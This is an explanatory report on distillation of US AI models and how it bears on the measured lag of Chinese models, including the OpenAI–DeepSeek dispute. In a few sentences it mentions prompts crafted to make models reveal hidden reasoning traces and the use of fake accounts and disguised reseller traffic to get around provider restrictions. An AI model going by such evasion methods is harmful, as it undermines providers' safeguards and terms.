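# Distillation from US model outputs and the measured AI lag between China and the United States

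## What it means to train on another company's model outputs

Distillation is the practice of training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Distillation matters when comparing China and the United States because Chinese models tend to match American ones some months after the American release, and training on American outputs may be part of the reason they are that close. If so, the gap measured by test scores is smaller than it would be if Chinese developers had no American outputs to learn from. How much smaller depends first on what "training on outputs" involves, since people use the phrase for several different practices.

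Nine companies figure in most of the debate:

- OpenAI, of San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Anthropic, also of San Francisco, makes the Claude models.
- Google makes the Gemini models.
- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, makes the general-purpose model V3 and the reasoning model R1.
- Moonshot AI, of Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
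- MiniMax, of Shanghai, makes a series of models with names such as M2.
- Z.AI, of Beijing, makes the GLM models.
- StepFun, of Shanghai, makes the Step models.

The American companies keep the parameters of their best models secret and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive outputs. Providers count suspected distillation in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its response. The six Chinese companies have all released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In their advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse all six of distilling American models without permission.

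### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, to improve the probabilities.

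*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, outlines the two phases in which developers train a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across enormous datasets that include much of the public internet. Post-training then refines the model, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate high-quality example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts difficult problems itself, and training makes the approaches that pass a check more likely next time.

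Developers can use another model's text directly in pre-training or SFT, because both train a model to predict existing text, and the computation is the same whoever wrote it. Another model can help less with RL, though it can supply the problems or judge the answers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out that the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing in RL. He therefore expects distillation to become harder to benefit from as RL plays a larger part in making the best models.

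CNAS instead emphasizes that a teacher model's early help compounds. A model that has been through good SFT solves more problems during RL, so it has more successes to learn from, and developers can feed those gains back into the pre-training of the next model. The two positions are compatible, since a lab could get a better start from American outputs and still need a great many chips of its own to finish training. But they lead to different guesses about how much time the outputs save.

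### Matching probabilities and imitating text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), three researchers at Google, popularised the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, where it had a narrower meaning than it does now. A very large model, or an average of many models, gives good predictions but costs too much to run for millions of users, so they wanted to transfer what it had learned to a small model. In ordinary training, the small model is given only the correct answer for each example. In distillation, the large model acts as a teacher and also gives a probability for every wrong answer. For a picture of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one still many times higher than the probability it gives "carrot". These relative probabilities contain information about how the teacher generalises, so the small model, or student, is trained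 to match the full set, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets.

Many of these probabilities are too small to affect training as they stand. The remedy is a number called the temperature, *T*, in the formula that turns the model's raw score *z* for each answer into a probability *q*:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Normally *T* is 1. Suppose a teacher model that recognises handwritten digits gives an image a probability of almost 1 of being a 2, one in a million of being a 3, and one in a billion of being a 7. At *T* = 20, the same scores give 2, 3 and 7 weights in the ratio of roughly 1 to 0.5 to 0.35, so the student can now learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The student trains at the higher temperature and runs at *T* = 1 afterwards.

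Hinton and colleagues tried this on a standard set of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. The first run had no protection against overfitting, which makes the benefit of soft targets look larger. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, which they tuned on the test set, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s entirely from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when classifying other digits.

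An API customer usually cannot train a student to match the teacher's full probabilities because, as Lambert notes in Interconnects, providers do not expose the information this requires. The customer gets text, which means one token at each position where the teacher had a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Enough repeated samples would in principle reveal the same probabilities, but each example contains much less information, so the student needs more of them. For a closed American model, "distillation" therefore nearly always means imitating sampled text, which Lambert thinks is better called "synthetic data". Anyone who has the teacher's parameters, either because they built the model or because its makers published them, can still match the full probabilities.

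### Four uses of a teacher

The meaning of "distillation" has since widened further. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) extends the term to using a strong model as a judge during reinforcement learning, and CNAS distinguishes four ways a developer can use a teacher model.

The simplest way to train on another company's model outputs is to have that model write training examples. In March 2023, Stanford University researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta model whose parameters had leaked, on 52,000 outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost about $600 and behaved a good deal like ChatGPT, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in WLUG's *Phrase Of The Week*, a post on a New Zealand mailing list.

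A developer can also collect reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. If the question is 17 times 24, a student model learns little from the answer, 408. It learns more from a trace that calculates 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then adds them, because that method works on other numbers. Many American providers hide the traces for this reason. CNAS says that carefully written prompts can still get models to reveal them, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. Sokhansanj sees no evidence that anyone has obtained full hidden traces.

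Developers also use teacher models to clean data, and this is probably very common. A developer with a million maths solutions from the web might ask the teacher to flag any that contain a false step, then train on the rest. Lambert describes most distillation as "rather benign" processing of this kind, in which a model reads and refines a lot of existing material to produce a small amount of good training text.

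The last use is grading. During RL, the student might write ten versions of a program, and the teacher scores each against a list of requirements. Training then reinforces what the student did in the better versions. Some tasks don't need a capable grader. CNAS gives the example of checking that 1 + 2 = 3, and contrasts it with converting an entire codebase into another programming language, where only a highly capable model can judge whether every interconnected feature still works.

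When a teacher model is used to clean or grade training data, little of its wording reaches the student, because the teacher only selects or scores text written by others or by the student itself. A model trained with heavy use of an American grader may therefore show none of the grader's phrasing, so the absence of such phrasing is weak evidence that its makers worked alone. The number of exchanges with a teacher is also a poor measure of how much the student gained, since a response may contain a single grade or thousands of tokens of reasoning. Lambert reports many cases in which training on a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and he regards choosing and preparing such data as a research problem in its own right.

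### Where the outputs come from

American outputs can also reach a Chinese model by accident, because people post what ChatGPT and its rivals write, and developers collect those posts when they gather web pages for pre-training. Willems (2025) argues in *The Fair Use Paradox* that once machines write most of the web, training and distillation become indistinguishable. He also raises the case of a researcher who publishes a collection of ChatGPT responses that somebody else later trains on. He gives no figures for either route. Both affect how to read the evidence, because a model can pick up the habits of American models even if its developer never opened an account with an American provider. Closing the APIs would not remove the outputs already on the web.

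In much distillation, developers use their own large model to train a smaller, cheaper one. CNAS notes that Black Forest Labs did this with its image generator, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers distill models within its service. A distilled model may even outperform the public version of the larger model it learned from. Lambert believes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus in good part because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

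Developers can also use outputs from open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines without an account and without the provider seeing what they do. The licence that comes with the parameters sets the conditions of use. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI published, among the teacher models that Moonshot used.

American developers also train on one another's outputs. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. In testimony that Sokhansanj quotes, he added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Lambert's team used millions of hours of processor time to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, an open model with an SFT dataset of about 20 billion tokens. The Chinese companies are accused of distilling at an unusual scale and through accounts they had no right to hold.

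### What the providers forbid, and what the law does

American providers object mainly on contractual grounds. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from accessing its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 bars customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's, with exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for in-house models that mainly sort or classify data. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar ban. Anthropic and OpenAI both assign ownership of the outputs to the customer, but the customer agrees not to use them for this purpose.

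A promise binds only the party that made it, according to *AI distillation and the law*, a commentary in Monash University's Monash Lens. A company that finds Claude's answers on a public web page has made no such promise, and one that buys access through layers of resellers may be hard to tie to any agreement. When a provider does catch a breach, its easiest remedy is to suspend the account. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model builders worried about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, and that no provider took action against the smaller ones.

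Breaking such a promise is not in itself a crime. Sokhansanj explains that since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, an ordinary breach of a website's terms generally does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking. Using false accounts or borrowed credentials may well violate it, especially after a provider has cut someone off. Copyright gives providers little protection, because American law requires a human author.

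Trade secret law is more contested. Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed because anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* disagrees, arguing that fake accounts and disguised traffic already count as improper means of acquiring a secret under federal law. Both arguments depend on how the developer gained access to the model, and *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) also ties the legal stakes to access. Members of Congress were still proposing new measures in October 2026. That month, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a plan for NIST, the US standards agency, to help counter foreign campaigns.

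## How the lag is measured and what distillation does to the measurement

To express a lag in months, an analyst picks a score, finds the date each country first had a model that reached it, and subtracts one date from the other. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed and no open-weight model had beaten it.

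A lag measured up to the present grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Measuring the lag on release day gives a smaller number because it leaves out this wait.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch measures the lag as the time Chinese models took to match each frontier score.

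CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from exam scoring called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

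CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, scored 800. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so its odds of solving any given task were about three times as high. The nearest American match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

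The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it matched each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed most like it. On 70 tests of narrow skills, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Z.AI's GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that take many steps. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, has a later figure for cybersecurity.

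| Source and date | Comparison | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and US models | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Nine benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | ECI | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
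| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread reflects real change between 2023 and late 2026, but much of it comes from the choice of tests. Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone range from two to eight months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses another Artificial Analysis index, puts the model 2.2 months behind.

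CAISI measured a longer lag mainly because its tests included some on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which the model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are also not public, they scored 46% and 63%. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it had the results, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look bad. Its weighting still affects the result, because each domain counts equally and the three mathematics tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 together count no more than abstract reasoning. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, found a similar split, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6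 on public ones.

The results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, show how much the measured lag depends on the skill tested. Until then, American policymakers had relied on estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the evaluation site Arena in front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest frontier models in cybersecurity. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on general ability. He dates the model from the day its parameters became public, which Moonshot had planned for 27 July, so his figure includes about 11 days when customers could already use it.

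The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, an ECI of 145.3, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2. The scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and GPT-5.2, released almost three months after Qwen3-Max, both fall inside that interval. A difference of a month or two between lag estimates for a single model may therefore mean very little, though averages over several models are steadier.

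The categories "open-weight" and "Chinese" overlap, but they are not interchangeable, though people often treat them that way. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its API, so it counts in a comparison of countries but not in one of open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-oss and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight and American. Epoch AI once estimated that open-weight models were three months behind on average, less than half its estimate for Chinese models. By Raschka's count, Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. The best open-weight model is currently Chinese, so his three-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reasonable estimate of the Chinese lag on that index, unless a Chinese company has a better closed model.

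These figures compare public releases. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American labs hold their models back longer than Chinese labs do, the actual lag would be longer than the measured one.

### From the measured lag to the counterfactual lag

The figures above are measured lags. The counterfactual lag is what the delay would have been if Chinese developers had been unable to train on American outputs. Two corrections connect them:

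$$\text{counterfactual lag} = \text{measured lag} + \text{months hidden by benchmark inflation} + \text{months saved by distillation}$$

Benchmark inflation means that scores on public tests overstate how well a model does on comparable tasks it has not seen. It makes the measured lag too short only to the extent that it raises Chinese models' scores more than American models' scores, since equal inflation cancels out.

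Here is an example with invented numbers. An American model scores 70 on a public test in January, and a Chinese model first scores 70 in July, so the measured lag is six months. On fresh tasks of the same kind, however, the Chinese model only matches an American model from the previous November. The lag in real ability is therefore eight months, and score inflation hid two of them. Now suppose that the same Chinese lab, with the same chips and staff but no American outputs, would have needed until October to build an equally able model. Distillation saved it three months, so the counterfactual lag is 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 months, from November to October.

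It is easy to count the same months twice. CAISI's eight-month figure already includes some of the correction for inflation, because some of its tests are unpublished, so adding the full correction would overstate the lag. Distillation may also cause some of the inflation, if the American outputs resemble the questions on public tests. Suppose that, in the invented case, removing the outputs sets the lab back four months on the public test, but one of those months reflects only familiarity with the test. Adding all four would give a lag of 12 months instead of 11.

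The months saved by distillation also depend on what the lab would have done instead. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, points out that China has plenty of experts who could write training data of similar quality. The developer suspects that Chinese labs prefer to distill because paying and managing people is slow and expensive, and says Zyphra distills for the same reason. If so, distillation saves money as well as time, and a lab cut off from American models would replace some of the lost data by hiring experts. A lab short of money or experts would lose more time.

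The counterfactual lag also would not show what Chinese developers could do entirely on their own. The LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic computing power, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased RL environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise), espionage, returning researchers, and the help that engineers get from using American models in their work. Of these, the formula removes only distillation.

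Sources disagree on how much distillation has helped Chinese labs stay close to US labs. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, writes that limited computing power holds them back and that they have stayed close through loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. The Zyphra developer thinks that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and that the big gains come from RL. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a weak guess that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the difference in computing power has too. A steady lag is consistent with all three accounts, so the figures in the table don't show which is right.

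### Which date distillation moves

The lag is the time between the release of an American model and the date a Chinese lab reaches the same level. Distillation of American models affects only the second date, because OpenAI releases a model on the same day whether or not a Chinese lab later trains on its outputs.

For many purposes, the measured lag needs no correction for distillation. A company or an intelligence service that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the same abilities wherever they came from, and the measured lag, corrected for inflation, is the right measure for anyone who wants to know what Chinese models can do today. Distillation confounds the measurement when someone treats the lag as a measure of independent ability, for instance to predict what would happen if American models stopped improving.

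That prediction matters in the debate over whether the United States could slow its own AI development without an agreement with China. If China is six months behind and would keep its present pace, a six-month American pause would let it catch up. *America First*, a newsletter essay, questions whether China would keep that pace. Some people who fear that China would overtake the United States also say that China has progressed by copying public American models, which would mean that its progress depends on American progress. Tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore want to know what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. The answer would also depend on how much Chinese labs could still learn from existing American models, which would remain available during a pause in new releases.

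### How soon a teacher can help

A lab cannot train on a model's outputs before it has access to the model. It then needs time to collect the outputs and time to train on them. For any particular teacher, this sets an earliest date for the student:

$$t_{\text{student}} \geq t_{\text{teacher}} + t_{\text{collection}} + t_{\text{training}}$$

Collection can start almost as soon as a model is released. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude model during a MiniMax distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Training takes longer, and Epoch AI uses three months as a round figure for a new training run. A final round of fine-tuning should take much less time, and a lab that uses an American model as a grader can switch to a newer one partway through RL.

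*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists the American models that Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared to match: GPT-5.6 Sol was seven days older, Fable 5 was 37 days older, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 49 days older. A week is too short to collect outputs, train on them and prepare a release, so GPT-5.6 Sol can hardly have contributed anything. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 might have supplied material for late fine-tuning, but not for a three-month training run. Moonshot could still have drawn on Claude Opus 4.6 and older American models at any stage of Kimi K3's development, because they had been available for months.

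The same limit applies to a lab that only imitates the newest teacher. If collection takes one month and training takes three, the lab will always be at least four months behind. A lab that gets closer must have used a shorter process or added something other than imitation, such as its own RL. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days, too soon for a full three-month run on Fable 5.1's outputs. When a lag is longer than the limit, the dates alone can't rule out pure imitation, a shorter process or other additions.

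### The experiment that outsiders cannot run

In May 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said there was no good quantitative analysis of distillation's contribution. A month later, CNAS explained why this is difficult. Measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it, and comparing the results.

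An outsider would need the developer's baseline model, its proprietary training data and the distilled data, which came through many American hosts. CNAS says analysts can obtain none of the three. Even if they could, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. The result might also go out of date quickly, because the amount an American grader helps may be very different on problems that take 10 million tokens to solve than on problems that take 10,000.

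The experiment would also measure something narrower than the counterfactual lag. It could overstate the months saved, because the second model would have nothing in place of the missing data, whereas a real lab would look for substitutes. It could also understate them, because both models might start from web text and earlier models that already contained American outputs.

Comparing finished models takes fewer resources, but CNAS warns that the results have more than one explanation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. In CAISI's figures, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Distillation could produce this pattern if coding skill is easier to extract from a teacher model. Chinese developers may also have chosen to spend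 scarce computing power on coding because customers pay for it. Or their coding scores may be inflated, since only the coding test is public.

CNAS therefore recommends smaller controlled experiments, more study of what Chinese developers tell one another, and investigation of the resellers that supply access. The closest to a numerical estimate came from Epoch AI in April, before Brundage's remark. Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab reach similar broad capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It estimates that Chinese labs have roughly a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Converting the saving into months requires further assumptions about how quickly a lab could otherwise obtain the computing power or learn to do without it. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer still described distillation's influence on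 Chinese capabilities only as "plausibly significant", and argued that distillation deserves particular attention because it is comparatively fixable.

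## OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about a month after V3, the model it builds on. Like OpenAI's o1, which was released in preview in September 2024, R1 works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek said that R1 matched or beat leading American models on a range of benchmarks and had cost far less to build. On Monday 27 January, technology stocks tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion. Within two days, American officials and companies were suggesting that DeepSeek had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs.

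### The accusations of January 2025

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. He did not say what the evidence was, as Bloomberg noted in *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025).

OpenAI was more cautious, telling the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). In a press statement, it said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". Headlines tended to omit these qualifications, as Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) did. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*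 that OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence, but said it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and revoke the accounts responsible.

The most specific claim came from anonymous sources, who told Bloomberg that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. The researchers believed these people might have links to DeepSeek. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor, alerted OpenAI. The sources said the activity could violate OpenAI's terms of service, or could mean the group was getting around limits on how much data it could obtain. Both companies then blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

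The sources were unsure who the users were and did not say what the users did with the data. DeepSeek had not yet released V3 or R1, so the outputs could have been used to train either model. The preview of o1 was available that autumn, but OpenAI did not release the full version until December, which left DeepSeek very little time to collect the full version's outputs and train on them before releasing R1.

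### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025, members of both parties on the House Select Committee on China endorsed the accusation. Their report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create its model. The executive summary does not name the law in question. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model unlawfully.

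The House committee cited testimony from OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025), so the committee's finding adds little independent support to what OpenAI had already told the press. The committee's executive summary also quotes an unnamed American AI executive who thought the US lead was closer to three months than to the 18 months some in the industry claimed. The summary contains no estimate of how much longer the lead would have been without distillation.

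### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been pre-trained but not post-trained. One of them, R1-Zero, learned by RL alone, without worked examples of reasoning. It attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and earned rewards for correct answers in the required format. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team started again from V3-Base to build R1. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, then ran RL, more SFT and a final round of RL.

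In the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base learned only from "plain web pages and e-books", without any synthetic data. They acknowledge that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. They also say that during the cooldown, the last part of pre-training, they "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" and used only "naturally occurring" data.

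DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it.

Even if DeepSeek's account is true, the company's training data could still include OpenAI's outputs. By DeepSeek's definition, a web page containing ChatGPT answers counts as naturally occurring data, and the company does not estimate how much of its data came from such pages.

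The larger gap concerns post-training. DeepSeek's statement about synthetic data covers V3-Base, but V3 then went through SFT and RL, and some of the data from that stage went into R1. Guo and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer preprint of the same paper, reports that about 200,000 of the 800,000 examples in R1's main round of SFT covered non-reasoning tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and that some of these came from V3's SFT data. It also reports that V3 polished reasoning traces for R1, checked some of its answers and compared pairs of responses to help train a grader. If V3's SFT data included OpenAI's outputs, R1 could have learned from them indirectly. The denial to the referees would not rule this out, because it concerns only copied reasoning.

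DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check any of these statements against it. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on what they disclose, found no information about how the company acquires its data.

### Whether R1 copied o1's reasoning

Some press accounts, such as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*, took the accusation to mean that R1 had learned from another model's reasoning steps. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users, so an ordinary customer could not have collected them. Carefully written prompts can sometimes get around this restriction, but Sokhansanj sees no evidence that anyone has obtained full traces. It is more plausible that R1 learned from o1's visible responses. Nolan points out that these also proceeded step by step and might have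 been enough to help train a rival.

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not need o1's traces. During reinforcement learning, the share of problems it solved on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

The next stage shows how much a small set of traces can help. After SFT on the few thousand starting examples, and before any RL, the first version of R1 solved 59.0% of the same problems. If those examples had come from o1, they would have saved DeepSeek a great deal of work. But according to Guo and colleagues, they came from R1-Zero. The team had it solve each problem several times, kept the readable solutions with correct answers, and used V3 and human annotators to improve the writing. The finished R1 solved 79.8%, only two points more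 than R1-Zero, so by this account DeepSeek already had a good source of traces in-house.

That argument depends on DeepSeek's description of how it trained R1-Zero. Anyone can download the model and check its scores, but the download does not include a record of the training data. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he could not be 100% sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. He thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them, because other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested that RL alone could produce very high performance.

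OpenAI's text may still have helped R1-Zero before RL began, because RL can only reinforce good solutions that a model already finds some of the time. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the researcher Kambhampati gives an example in which training turns a correct answer from one of a model's 15 most probable guesses into its top guess. V3-Base was already good at guessing, and the OpenAI answers in its web data may be part of the reason. Most of those answers probably came from models older than o1, since DeepSeek released V3 only three months after the o1 preview. Learning from the older models' answers would not amount to copying o1's reasoning.

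### OpenAI's letter of February 2026

OpenAI made more detailed accusations a year later. On 12 February 2026, it sent the House committee a letter about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. OpenAI said that accounts its internal review had linked to DeepSeek employees reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. It said DeepSeek employees had also written code to obtain outputs from American models automatically, and it described networks of unauthorised resellers.

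Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quoted other parts of the letter when he testified to the committee in April. According to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), OpenAI described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" and said that it had seen signs of distillation by several major Chinese developers and some university labs. OpenAI said these groups had gone beyond collecting text to train on and were also using its models to filter data and to give feedback that human graders would otherwise provide.

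In January 2025 the accusers had only suspected a link to DeepSeek. In the letter, OpenAI tied accounts to DeepSeek employees. But the letter mainly concerns what DeepSeek did after releasing R1, which Bloomberg says was meant to train R1's successor, so it is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1 itself. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, treated that question as settled and said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

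### Access, collection, training and improvement

The case against DeepSeek combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Published support | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek employees had access to OpenAI's models | OpenAI's letter links accounts to them | OpenAI's account records |
| They collected outputs in bulk | Microsoft's reported observation in 2024, and OpenAI's description of automated requests | Logs showing what they asked for, when and how much |
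| The outputs entered training | OpenAI's assertion, and DeepSeek's admission about web pages | DeepSeek's training data |
| The outputs materially improved R1 | No direct evidence | Training R1 with and without them |

Commentators often infer one claim from another without further evidence. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says that DeepSeek employees got around OpenAI's restrictions, "thereby allowing" the company's models to train on ChatGPT. Mahmood testified that DeepSeek had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples for its early distillation, and cited the company's R1 paper. The paper describes a few thousand examples, but it says R1-Zero generated them.

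Mahmood also says that independent reporting has corroborated the accusation, citing two news articles from January 2025. Nolan's article reports what Sacks and OpenAI said, and the other is about OpenAI's own investigation. Much of the public case about R1 similarly originates with OpenAI and Microsoft.

OpenAI can see its own account records, so it is well placed to know who had access. But it competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot inspect those records. The claim that employees had access is still the best supported of the four.

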